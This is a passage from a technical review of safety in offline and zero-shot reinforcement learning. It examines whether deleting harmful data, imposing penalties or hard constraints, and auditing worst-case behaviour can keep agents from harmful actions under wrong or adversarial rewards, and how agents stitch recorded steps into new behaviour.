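However, BREEZE uses the values again at the last step, when it draws several candidate actions from the network and executes the one with the highest score. If the network produces the action of turning right once in a thousand draws and the agent draws ten candidates, the chance that at least one of them is a right turn is about 1%. Under a ledge reward, a right turn will probably score highest if it appears. Over 300 passes through the corridor, that adds up to a 95% chance of at least one fall. Still, choosing the best of ten can multiply the chance of an error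 by at most ten, even if the user makes the reward a million times larger, whereas the exponential has no such limit. The network's own error rate remains uncertain and can vary with the task vector, which the network takes as an input.

BREEZE also only partly solves the original problem, because its update for F and B takes some next actions from the data and the rest from the learned policy.

The method performs well with limited data. With 100,000 transitions, it beat plain FB, VC-FB and MC-FB in eleven of the twelve combinations. On the walker with the most varied exploration data, it scored 525, against 264 for plain FB and 350 for VC-FB. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues did not measure how often the agent's actions fell outside the data.

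*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2025) uses the same kind of weighting with a simpler network. The policy learns to make each recorded action more likely, in proportion to the exponential of its advantage. On nine D4RL running and hopping datasets, plain FB averaged 22 and the weighted version averaged 77, level with established agents trained on each task with its rewards. On a simulated humanoid, the weighting produced a usable agent where the unweighted version scored near zero.

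On locomotion data from undirected exploration, however, the weighting lowered the scores. Cetin and colleagues note that earlier work found the same for agents trained on one task. Results for plain FB also vary widely. On one D4RL dataset, which contains partly expert data from a running robot, Jeen and colleagues report a score of 3 for it, while Cetin and colleagues, who tuned their settings for each environment, report 92. Whether an unconstrained agent goes wrong can evidently depend on details unrelated to the data's contents.

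An agent can also leave the data because its network is too simple to copy them. Their simpler network produces a bell curve over actions, which Cetin and colleagues point out is generally too simple for the distribution it has to copy. Suppose half the records show the vacuum cleaner steering left around a table leg and half show it steering right. The best-fitting bell curve is centred straight ahead, so the robot drives into the leg, even though every recorded run avoided it and the robot imitated the data as well as its network allowed. A diffusion network is less likely to make this error because it can represent both routes separately.

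Cetin and colleagues' agents normally draw several actions and execute the highest-valued one, as BREEZE does. The team turned this step off for a simulated kitchen robot, whose data contain a very narrow range of actions, to avoid relying on values for actions outside the data.

### Choosing tasks instead of actions

Other recent methods keep closer to the data by controlling the task vector. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) derive the agent's practice tasks from stretches of recorded behaviour instead of using random task vectors. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector rewards nearly all achievable behaviour about equally, so the agent learns little from practising with it. Scores rose by 20% on average with the derived tasks. The researchers acknowledge that these tasks may underrepresent behaviour that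 is feasible but rarely recorded.

That restricts only what the agent practises. The policy still trains with an algorithm that may choose any action. A user can also supply a task vector unlike any the agent has practised, and the agent will respond with some policy.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* acts later, when the user supplies the reward. It searches for a better task vector and estimates, for each candidate, how the resulting policy's occupancy compares with that of the data:

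w(s, a) = occupancy under the policy ÷ occupancy in the data.

The pretrained F and B already provide an estimate of this ratio, so the search needs no further training of the agent. It looks for a policy with high reward on recorded pairs, weighted by w, minus a penalty when w is far from 1. Pairs outside the data get a weight of 0, so any reward a policy might collect there doesn't count.

The search gives an honest user a policy that relies less on guesses. But it only selects among the pretrained policies, so it cannot find a support-restricted policy unless pretraining produced one. The person who supplies the reward also runs the search, so a malicious user can skip it.

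### How a reward outbids a penalty

A penalty on out-of-data actions is finite, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the network correctly predicts where the right turn in the corridor leads, although no record shows it. With a reward of 1 per step at the ledge, the right turn is worth 10 and the left turn 0. If the penalty lowers the value of the right turn by 8, the right turn is still worth 2 more than the left, so the agent takes it. The same happens with any reduction below 10.

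The penalty has to be this large because the agent incurs it once but collects the reward at every later step. If the user multiplies the reward by 100, the right turn is worth 1,000 and the penalty has to exceed that. No fixed penalty is large enough for every reward. The same is true of the terms that pull some simulated humanoids towards recorded human motion, because their weights are also finite.

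Normalising rewards closes this gap. Jeen and colleagues train on task vectors of one fixed length, and multiplying a reward by 100 only makes its task vector 100 times longer. An agent that rescales every task vector to the training length therefore behaves the same for both rewards. The rescaling has to happen inside the agent so that the user cannot skip it.

If the trainer knows the limits on rewards, they can work out how large the penalty must be. When every reward lies between −1 and 1, an action is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) and at least −1/(1 − γ), so no action can beat another by more than 2/(1 − γ). This maximum gap is 20 for γ = 0.9, and the corridor reaches it when the ledge has a reward of 1 and the goal a reward of −1. The gap is 100 for γ = 0.98, which Jeen and colleagues used in most environments. Subtracting more than the maximum gap from the value of every out-of-data action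 in every state would work as well as prohibiting those actions. The trained penalties do not reduce values this much everywhere, because training adjusts them toward a moderate average.

A hard constraint removes out-of-data actions before the agent compares any values, so the size of the reward doesn't matter. The program that classifies actions as recorded or not can still make mistakes, but if it doesn't take the task vector as input, its mistakes are the same for every reward. The trainer can then look for them before release by sampling permitted actions in many states and comparing them with the records. Nobody can test a penalty this way, because whether it keeps the agent to recorded actions depends on a reward that doesn't exist yet.

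A hard constraint based on a separate model of the data, trained without rewards, is therefore the better safeguard against unknown rewards. BREEZE is mathematically close to this design, but its network combines imitation and the task in one step.

### Clumsy errors and competent harm

An agent can leave its data because it wrongly predicts what an action will bring, or because it predicts correctly and the reward favours a harmful result. In the maze, plain FB preferred left tilts because it had overestimated them, and it made no progress. In the outbidding example, the robot competently does harm by turning right, because it correctly predicts the fall and the reward favours it.

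Almost all the evidence so far concerns accidental errors. The experiments reward useful tasks such as walking, running and reaching, and none was designed to offer a reward that only an out-of-data action could earn. Plain FB's low scores show that its estimates were poor, which limits what a malicious user could do with it. But it can still cause harm by accident when the harm is one step away, as it is for a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs.

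An agent that is guessing outside its data is unlikely to cause harm that takes many correct steps. If it has to make ten out-of-data moves in a row and guesses each one correctly half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Penalties and weighted imitation address clumsy errors, and the improved scores suggest they work fairly well.

As a network's predictions improve, the agent strays from its data by mistake less often, but its guesses about deleted actions may also become more accurate. A penalty that was large enough to suppress noise may then be too small to outweigh a real payoff. The ten guesses are also not independent, since a network that correctly predicts what happens at one ledge may well predict it at all of them.

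## What do agents with limited data do when the reward is wrong?

The largest test of wrong rewards used ordinary offline agents, each trained from scratch on a single reward. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including trial runs used to choose settings. They replaced the reward on every transition in the recorded data with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then scored each agent by the true reward, which it had never been trained on.

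The experiments covered five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic because each trains its policy against low value estimates that still fit the data. CQL penalises high values for unrecorded actions. IQL learns values from recorded actions only and has no explicit pessimism. The decision transformer (DT) predicts which action would follow in a recorded run with a given return, rather than maximising reward.

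### Running with the reward reversed

Fifteen datasets came from D4RL, five for each of three simulated robots. The one-legged hopper and the two-legged walker2d get a point for every step they stay upright, plus their forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Their runs end if they fall. The halfcheetah's reward is only its speed minus the effort penalty, and falling does not end its run. On D4RL's scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained agent, "replay" data from everything such an agent did while learning, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of half-trained and expert agents.

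The scores for ATAC, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Dataset | Average in the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
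| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, agents trained on a reversed reward, which favors the opposite of the task, scored twice the average of the data and higher than agents trained on the true reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had already noticed in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that zero or constant rewards often suffice on D4RL, but the reversed reward is a harder test.

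Li and colleagues also deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker2d data before adding wrong rewards. These runs are the closest existing test of curation against a harmful reward, because the hazard, falling, has been removed from the data and the reversed reward penalizes the agent for every step it stays upright. On the medium walker2d data, ATAC agents with the reversed reward stayed up for 999.8 of 1,000 steps on average, while CQL agents trained on the same data with the same reward stayed up for 322. Both had equally little information about falling, so that lack of information cannot explain why the ATAC agents stayed up.

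Some of these results are due largely to deleting the falls. On hopper data from random actions, ATAC scored between 18 and 31 with wrong rewards and only 5.6 with the true one. It scored 18.8 with the true reward once the falls were deleted, so much of the apparent benefit of a wrong reward came from the deletion. On the medium walker2d data, CQL's score dropped from 81.4 to 2.0 with zero reward, but it dropped almost as far, to 2.1, with the true reward and the falls deleted. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's training becomes unstable without signals that mark the end of a run.

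The other fifteen datasets came from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Each contained 10 runs by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with noise added. Averaged over the tasks, ATAC succeeded 73% of the time with the true reward, 72% with zero reward and 71% with the reversed reward. Plain imitation of the data also succeeded 71% of the time. Reversing the reward lowered IQL's average from 69% to 56%.

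These figures somewhat overstate how well the algorithms would do in practice. For every algorithm except DT, the team tried up to four settings on each dataset with each reward and kept the one with the best true score, which a user with only a wrong reward could not do. The choice mattered, since ATAC's most pessimistic setting scored best on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets when the reward was reversed, but on only 4 when it was correct.

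### The worst behaviour the data allow

A wrong reward still affects a pessimistic agent. With the replay data and the reversed reward, PSPI's hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0 in every training run, about what a hopper scores by standing still the whole time. The reversed reward penalized moving forward, and the data contained no falls, so the hopper apparently stood still.

The halfcheetah data show the same thing. A reversed reward favours running backwards, but half-trained and expert agents run forwards. Trained on a mix of their data with the reversed reward, ATAC scored 41.0, almost exactly the half-trained agents' average. It had learned the slower of the two recorded gaits. When the data came from random actions, CQL with the reversed reward scored −5.4, worse than random movement, which suggests that it had learned to copy some backward motion in the data.

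This fits the theorem that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises its reward subject to staying inside the data. Li and colleagues call the incentive to stay inside the data the "survival instinct". This incentive leads to good scores only if the behaviours that remain possible are good ones, a property of the data they call "positive data bias".

They define it by the worst case. Take a class of wrong rewards, and for each one take every policy that solves the constrained problem to within a tolerance δ. The data have a positive bias of 1/ε if all these policies satisfy

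V(π*) − V(π) ≤ ε + O(δ),

where V is the expected return under the true reward, π* is the best policy, and O(δ) is an allowance that shrinks in proportion to δ. If ε is 0, the bias is infinite, and every reward in the class leads to near-optimal behaviour.

In the corridor, suppose the true reward is 1 per step at the goal, so the best return is 9. If the data contain only the left turn, the robot turns left under every reward and the bias is infinite. If the data also include runs in which the robot waits at the start, a robot trained on the reversed reward waits forever and earns a true return of 0, so ε is 9 and the bias falls to 1/9. The robot still never goes over the ledge. Positive bias is therefore a stronger property than safety needs, because it ensures that the agent does its task despite a wrong reward, whereas safety requires only that the harmful actions are missing from the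 data.

### Recordings that stop at the lava

Data can have a positive bias even when most of the recorded behaviour is bad. Li and colleagues' grid world contains a key, which is the goal, and some lava. Of the 500 runs in its dataset, 400 follow the same path into the lava and 100 follow the best path to the key. Recording stopped when a run touched the lava, but a run that reached the key could stay there until the 20-step limit.

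An agent that imitated the most common action walked into the lava and got a return of −1.19. A pessimistic learner called PEVI reached the key and got 0.92, the highest possible return, whether it was given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones. It went to the key even under the reversed reward, which gave 1 for touching the lava and −1 for reaching the key.

PEVI computes values backwards from the last step. If the data contain no action from a state at a given step, it gives that state a lower value than anything the agent could earn by sticking to recorded actions. Recording stopped at the lava, so the lava gets this low value, and so does every path leading into it. Only the path to the key has recorded actions all the way to step 20. If the operators had let the lava runs continue to step 20, the path through the lava would have had them too, and the agent would have taken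 it under the reversed reward.

The hopper data have a similar bias. Runs end when the hopper falls, so longer runs tend to be better, and in the medium data the score is almost proportional to the length. Meta-World data generally have no such bias, because the original simulator runs every attempt for 500 steps, whether or not it succeeds. Li and colleagues introduced the bias by ending each run at success and marking the goal as a place where the robot could stay indefinitely.

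### More varied data, more room for a wrong reward

To estimate the bias of real data, Li and colleagues train an agent on each of the three wrong rewards and compute

Ĵ* ÷ max(Ĵ* − the lowest of the three true returns, 0),

where Ĵ* is an estimate of the best possible return. Using normalised scores with 100 as the best, ATAC's results give a bias of about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.9 for the replay data. A bias of 1 would mean that the worst of the wrong rewards led to a score of 0. The estimate is optimistic because the definition covers every reward in a class and the formula tries only three.

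More varied data help an agent when the reward is right, but also make it more sensitive to mistakes in the reward. On hopper, going from medium data to the more varied replay data raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 84.8 to 101.5, but lowered its worst score with a wrong reward from 91.5 to 48.1. Replay data contain many ways of staying upright, including poor ones, and an agent trained with a wrong reward can learn any of them. Broader data help when the reward is right partly because, as *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) explains, they let a conservative learner tell bad actions from merely unrecorded ones.

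The halfcheetah data have no length bias, since every run lasts 1,000 steps. Agents trained on these data with wrong rewards mostly scored close to imitation or worse, except on the expert data, where nearly all the recorded behavior is good.

Weak pessimism is a separate cause of failure. This is clearest in the halfcheetah data because they contained no falls to delete. With the replay data and the reversed reward, IQL scored 18.1, below the data's average of 27.2, while ATAC scored 40.3. DT's scores changed little under wrong rewards on most datasets, but that is weak evidence of protection, because an agent that barely uses its reward would score about the same with any reward.

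Adding a harmless behaviour to the training data can therefore still have a drawback, because it gives a wrong reward another way to make the agent useless, though not dangerous. Li and colleagues also warn that if the data favour behaviour the user does not want, even a correct reward may not fix it.

### Deleting every costly step

Li and colleagues also tested curation directly on a benchmark of recordings of simulated robots from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), in which the simulator assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazard. They took the 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets for two robots, a point and a car, deleted every transition with a non-zero cost, and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the true reward.

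The benchmark scales cost so that 1 is the limit for a safe agent, equivalent to a total cost of 34.29 per run, which combines allowances of 20, 40 and 80. Return is scaled so that 0 is the lowest observed for the task and 1 is the highest. Each cell below gives the average return, then the average cost, over four datasets. The last column uses the benchmark's best specialised algorithm for each dataset. These algorithms had the full data, the cost labels and, in most cases, the cost limit.

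| Task | ATAC, filtered data | PSPI, filtered data | Best specialised algorithm, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.18; 0.78 | 0.18; 0.81 | 0.24; 0.83 |
| Button | 0.01; 1.05 | 0.03; 1.12 | 0.16; 1.51 |
| Goal | 0.47; 1.31 | 0.42; 1.32 | 0.46; 1.00 |
| Circle | 0.58; 4.68 | 0.54; 4.29 | 0.62; 1.50 |

ATAC stayed within the limit on nine of the 16 datasets, PSPI on six and the specialised algorithms on seven. Li and colleagues reasonably call this comparable performance from a simple filter. It is still a poor result by the standard of the proof, because the data contained no costly transitions and a support-restricted policy should therefore incur almost no cost. An agent that just meets the limit incurs about 34 units per run, and ATAC incurred about 204 on the harder car circle task.

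*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes circle tasks in a similar simulator as rewarding a robot for moving along a circle and penalising it for leaving a safe region. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets are hard, because specialised algorithms struggle with them too. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because on the easier point task a specialised algorithm had a cost of 0.69 and a higher return than ATAC, which had a cost of 2.79. Another possible cause is that the filter deletes the step across the boundary but keeps the fast approach to it. The network would then have to learn that a movement common in the data becomes unacceptable a few centimetres further on.

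On the 12 datasets without circles, Liu and colleagues' agents that imitated all the data, including unsafe runs, had an average cost of 1.06 and a return of 0.23. Their agents that imitated only whole runs within the cost limit had a cost of 0.60 and a return of 0.15. ATAC on filtered data had a cost of 1.04 and a return of 0.22, almost the same as imitating all the data. Nobody ran ATAC on the unfiltered data, so we don't know how much the filter reduced the cost, but removing whole runs looks safer than removing single steps.

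Later work also finds that safe data alone are not enough. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to transitions that never visit unsafe states, but warns that this does not strictly guarantee safety because fitting can give some probability to states outside the data. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), agents learn from pairs of recorded segments, with labels for which segment a person prefers and which are safe. When the researchers removed pairs in which the preferred segment or both segments were unsafe, the agents failed to learn safe behaviour because the algorithm needed unsafe examples to learn what to avoid.

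The learning algorithm still makes a large difference. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains groups of agents with a filter that corrects dangerous commands, then removes the filter. With three agents and four obstacles, agents trained with SAC, which is not restricted to recorded actions, collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for IQL. Neither algorithm avoided collisions among 16 agents, a situation missing from the data.

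### When an adversary writes the reward

Zero rewards give an agent no direction, and random rewards give it little more, because a network that cannot memorise every random label will learn that each action is worth about the same. The reversed reward is the only one of the three wrong rewards that pushes the agent away from the task, and nobody designed it to exploit a particular agent.

In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) study an adversary who tampers with the rewards in a dataset. When every reward was reversed, the average score across six pairings of a D4RL dataset with an algorithm fell from 81 to 17. On the medium-expert hopper data, TD3+BC, which combines value maximisation with imitation, fell from 105.9 to 16.9, whereas Li and colleagues' ATAC agents kept a score of 90.4. This difference probably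 comes from a combination of the algorithms, their settings and the deleted falls, so the robustness in Li and colleagues' results is not a general property of offline learning.

The adversary's own method uses a limited budget to raise the rewards of bad behaviours in the data and lower those of good ones. This reduced the average score to 55, compared with 69 when the adversary reversed 30% of the rewards at random. In a separate test on one hopper dataset, AWAC, which imitates recorded actions in proportion to their advantage, held up much better than three other algorithms.

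Xu and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm always finds nearly the best policy that the data support, then reversing every reward makes it find nearly the worst one. So a trainer choosing data should assume that an adversary can obtain the worst behaviour the data support, and should judge a dataset by that behaviour rather than by the dataset's average behaviour.

### Rewards that arrive after pretraining

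In all these experiments, the reward was a label on recorded transitions, so it could not reward going over a ledge that the data never show. The user of a zero-shot agent can reward this by naming the ledge as the goal. The wrong-reward experiments therefore don't test the attack that matters most for the proposal.

Li and colleagues' agents also had a million training steps to combine pessimism with one particular reward, and the best degree of pessimism depended on the reward. A zero-shot agent has to use the same degree of pessimism for every reward, chosen before any of the rewards exists. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) reports that zero-shot policies are often suboptimal because of errors in pretraining, in embedding tasks and in computing the task vector. A few tens of episodes of further practice improved the policies' scores by 10 to 40%.

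The results do not automatically carry over to FB agents, as the zero reward shows. Li and colleagues' pessimistic agents stayed upright without any reward because training gave low values to actions that led outside the data. An FB agent with a zero reward scores every action 0, and a penalty on values cannot change that, because multiplying F by a task vector of zeros always gives 0. The agent therefore has no preference for staying inside its data unless a separate rule enforces one.

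As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given harmful rewards to a zero-shot agent pretrained on filtered data. Papers on zero-shot agents tend to measure useful tasks. Bendib and colleagues, for instance, address misuse in one sentence, asserting that their method adds no harmful capabilities beyond those of existing offline methods. A researcher could run the missing test with existing tools by deleting the falls from walker2d data, pretraining VC-FB and BREEZE on the rest, supplying rewards for lying on the ground, and counting how often the walker falls.

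## What must be removed, if permitted steps can be joined into new behaviour?

The support argument limits which actions an agent takes in which states, but not the order in which it combines them. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's data contain 100 trajectories that all pass through the same spot in the hall, each with its own route in and its own route out. An agent that reaches this spot can leave by any of the 100 routes out, whichever way it came in, so it has up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways through. Only 100 of these appear in the data as complete journeys. The other 9,900 are new journeys made entirely of recorded steps. If the routes meet again in the kitchen and separate once more, there are up to a million ways through.

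Researchers call this joining of steps stitching, and they usually want more of it. Jeen illustrates it with a graph on which an agent finds the shortest path to a goal even if no recorded trajectory contains that path. A single trajectory can be enough to produce new behaviour. For example, a robot that once drove from the hall past a bedroom door and back can repeat that loop all night.

The proof still holds with stitching, because a step that never appears in the data, such as driving forward at the top of the stairs, can't appear in a stitched route either. Harms that come from a combination of steps are harder to prevent. Suppose that in trajectory 7 the robot drives through a puddle on its way to the hall, and in trajectory 31 it leaves the hall for a white carpet. In a third trajectory it does both, and the trainer deletes that one. This leaves the support unchanged, because trajectory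 7 still contains the way in and trajectory 31 the way out. To block the combination by deletion, the trainer has to remove every record of one of the two routes, which also removes 99 harmless combinations.

A better remedy is to include in the state whether the wheels are wet. The hall with wet wheels and the hall with dry wheels are then different states, so trajectories 7 and 31 no longer meet. Driving onto the carpet with wet wheels becomes a state-action pair that can be left out of the data. A counter of passes does the same for the bedroom door. Expanding the state this way requires more data, because a counter from 0 to 40 turns each state into 41 states, and a support-restricted agent needs recorded actions in every state it visits.

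### Which methods stitch?

Methods such as Q-learning and FB are built to stitch trajectories together. They compute the value of a step from the value of the next state, whichever trajectory that state came from, so a reward on the carpet raises the value of every route into the hall. Deleting harmful trajectories may therefore not be enough in practice.

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) studied imitation agents that learn which actions preceded a high return and are then asked to achieve one. They simulated a point moving around a wall and recorded datasets of 100 trajectories, each 400 steps long. In the "easy" dataset, some trajectories run upwards from the start and others run from the left side to the goal. The "hard" dataset also includes trajectories that leave the start in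 the wrong direction.

On the easy data, a simple network called RvS, which sees only the current state and the requested return, did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods. DT, the decision transformer from the wrong-reward experiments, which also sees the history, failed completely. Every recorded trajectory from the start had continued to the top of the board, so DT continued there too. On the hard data, RvS also failed, and TD3+BC struggled. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that RvS had followed the most common action until it reached states from which the data led to the goal, and had not used the requested return to stitch.

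So an imitator without memory joins trajectories by default. In the hall, it picks each exit one time in 100 regardless of how it arrived, and 99% of its journeys are combinations that nobody recorded. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with five states. One recorded policy goes from state 2 to state 5 and another from state 1 to state 4, both through state 3. An imitator trained on the pooled data that starts in state 2 ends in state 4 half the time, although neither recorded policy goes from state 2 to state 4.

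Reaching state 4 from state 2 on request is harder, because no training example has that start and that goal together. Ghugare and colleagues use "combinatorial generalisation" for the ability to reach a goal from a start when the agent has seen both, but never in the same trajectory. They found that the popular D4RL mazes hardly test this ability, since most of the test pairs already occur together in the data. They made new maze datasets in which each recorded policy stayed in its own region and the regions overlapped slightly. DT and RvS both did poorly on these, and giving DT ten times as much data, or more layers, barely helped.

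That failure is not a reliable safeguard. DT stitched in three of ten training runs on one tiny graph and in all ten on another. In the successful runs, the network had learned to ignore the goal and take an action that happened to be right. When Ghugare and colleagues changed the data so that this shortcut no longer worked, DT never stitched on either graph. Whether such an agent stitches can therefore depend on accidental regularities in the data that a trainer is unlikely to check.

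Ghugare and colleagues also found a simple way to make imitators stitch. They take a recorded step and its goal, find another trajectory that passes near that goal, and use a later state from that trajectory as a new goal for the same step. This improved RvS on five of six mazes and raised success by a factor of up to 2.5 across their tests.

### What later methods can join

Newer methods have largely solved those mazes. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, report these scores out of 100 on Ghugare and colleagues' point mazes:

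| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| RvS, better of two forms of augmentation | 97 | 55 | 38 |
| CompDiffuser | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The CompDiffuser method divides a long plan into overlapping pieces. It starts each piece as noise and removes the noise step by step, adjusting the piece to fit its neighbours where they overlap. Only the individual pieces have to resemble something in the data, so the plan as a whole can differ from anything in it.

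*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses reward-free data to build a graph like the one in the hall. The method groups states that lie a few steps apart into one node, links nearby nodes and searches for the shortest path. On the task that depends most on stitching, the agent scored 88.3, compared with 1.0 for the previous best method.

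*Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) also improved imitation, by training an imitator to predict a compressed description of later states as well as actions. This raised the average score from 26 to 35 on eight datasets from *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for reaching goals from recorded data. Most of these datasets contain only short trajectories, spanning at most four maze cells, while the test goals lie further away.

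Lawson and colleagues also ran an FB agent, with an added imitation term, on five of these datasets. It averaged 17, while their own method averaged 34 on the same data. FB agents can evidently stitch, but not yet well. Their poor stitching is weak protection, because an owner can retrain on the same data with a better algorithm.

Larger networks may stitch better without any special mechanism. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025), agents learned by trial and error to carry boxes to targets on a grid. During training, one of the three boxes was always already on its target, but the test required agents to move all three. Some agents managed this without dynamic programming, learning only from what followed in complete trajectories. Enlarging the network that estimates values reduced the gap between training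 and test performance more than switching to dynamic programming did. Ghugare and colleagues saw no such benefit from adding layers to DT, so the effect depends on the design. Still, a trainer who deletes whole trajectories should assume that a capable agent will join the remaining steps into any behaviour they allow.

### A shared state or a similar one

The trajectories in the hall met in exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out that this almost never happens outside small artificial worlds. They distinguish exact stitching, which joins two trajectories at a waypoint they both contain, from generalised stitching, where one trajectory ends at one waypoint and the next begins at another. Generalised stitching works only if the network treats different states as alike.

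Suppose one recording shows a household robot carrying a knife to a kitchen counter, and another shows it walking from the counter to a nursery with empty hands. If the state includes what the robot is holding, the two recordings share no state. If the data also show the robot putting the knife down, exact stitching lets it put down the knife and then walk to the nursery, which is harmless. Walking away from the counter with the knife in hand is an out-of-data action, so a support-restricted policy never does it.

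A network may not tell the two situations apart. The simulated humanoid in Lawson and colleagues' tests has a state of 69 numbers, and a robot with a knife might differ from one without in only a few of them. Some stitching methods are designed to treat nearby states as the same. Baek and colleagues measure the distance between states by the number of steps from one to the other. Laying down a knife takes only a few steps, so the robot with the knife and the robot without it could end up in the same node. Similarly, if Ghugare and colleagues' augmentation matched the two situations at the counter, it would create training examples in which carrying the knife is the right way to start a trip to the nursery. Whether the robot then laid the knife down at the counter would depend on how well its policy distinguished a full hand from an empty one.

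The data never contained the dangerous step, so the trainer cannot delete it. To prevent the behaviour by deletion, the trainer would have to remove every walk from the counter to the nursery, or every knife. The alternative is to make the rule that recognises recorded actions treat two states as different whenever the hand holds different things, however similar the states otherwise look.

Stitching can also lead an agent into states missing from its data when the start and the goal are both familiar. In another of Bortkiewicz and colleagues' tests, agents learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do in two familiar stages. A standard Q-learning agent was nearly perfect with one box but never succeeded with four. It typically failed by moving one box on to the final quarter before the others had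 completed the first stage, which produced an arrangement it had never seen. Checking that the data covers each part of a task therefore does not ensure that the agent will stay in familiar states while combining the parts.

### Deleting outcomes or deleting actions

A trainer can filter data by trajectory, by transition or by action. A trajectory filter deletes every run in which something harmful happened, while a transition filter deletes only the harmful step. An action filter deletes every record of an action in a given state, whatever the outcome. When Jeen and colleagues removed all left tilts from their maze data, they used a coarse action filter that covered every state.

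All three filters can remove a harmful state-action pair when outcomes are deterministic, but they give different results when outcomes are random, as on the slippery corridor floor. Suppose a robot crossing a narrow plank reaches the goal 90% of the time and falls off a ledge the other 10%. The data contain 1,000 crossings.

| What the trainer deletes | Crossings left | Apparent risk | True risk |
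|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Runs that went over the ledge | 900 | 0% | 10% |
| Transitions onto the ledge | 900 | 0% | 10% |
| Every crossing | 0 | None | None, if the agent keeps to its data |

Deleting only the bad outcomes can make the robot more dangerous, even for a careful user. Suppose the user sets a reward of 1 per step at the goal and −10 per step at the ledge, with γ = 0.9. Arriving at the goal is worth 10 and arriving at the ledge is worth −100. On the full data, a crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so a robot that can wait for a reward of 0 will wait. On the filtered data, which contain no crossings that end at the ledge, a crossing looks worth 10, so the robot crosses despite the penalty.

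Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe the same error in agents that imitate high returns. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure payment of 1 − ε and a gamble that pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. With ε = 0.1, the sure payment is 0.9 and the gamble is worth 0.1 on average. Only the gamble can pay 1, so an agent asked for a return of 1 always gambles. Keeping only the runs that ended well builds this error into the data before training begins.

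An action filter avoids this mistake, but it can make the goal unreachable, as in the slippery corridor. The trainer may prefer to keep actions whose risk is below some limit. Doing so no longer guarantees zero harm, because a reward can make the robot take a small risk as often as the data allow.

### Computing the worst case

For a small problem, the trainer can calculate how much harm the remaining data permit. The trainer sets the reward to 1 when the robot first enters a harmful state, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise, then solves for the best support-restricted policy. Without discounting, that policy's expected return is the highest probability of harm that any support-restricted policy can reach within the chosen number of steps.

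Let Wₙ(s) be that probability when the robot is in state s with n steps left, and let W₀ = 0. Then

Wₙ(s) = the maximum over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (1 if s′ is harmful, otherwise Wₙ₋₁(s′)), summed over the next states s′.

The calculation starts with one step left and works up, finding the most harmful support-restricted policy. Every reward leads the agent to some support-restricted policy, so no reward can make the agent do more harm than that policy does.

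In the plank example, suppose the data also show the robot returning safely from the goal to the start in one step. A user who rewards time at the goal gets a robot that crosses once, with a 10% chance of a fall. The audit finds a worse policy, which repeatedly crosses and returns. In 20 steps it attempts up to ten crossings, so the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The permitted actions have to come from the filtered data, but the probabilities P have to come from the full data. If the trainer has deleted the falls and takes both from the remaining data, the calculated risk will be zero. To detect harmful combinations of steps, such as driving through the puddle and then onto the carpet, the auditor also has to track whether the wheels are wet, even if the agent's own state omits this. The auditor can then find harmful combinations that no recorded trajectory contains.

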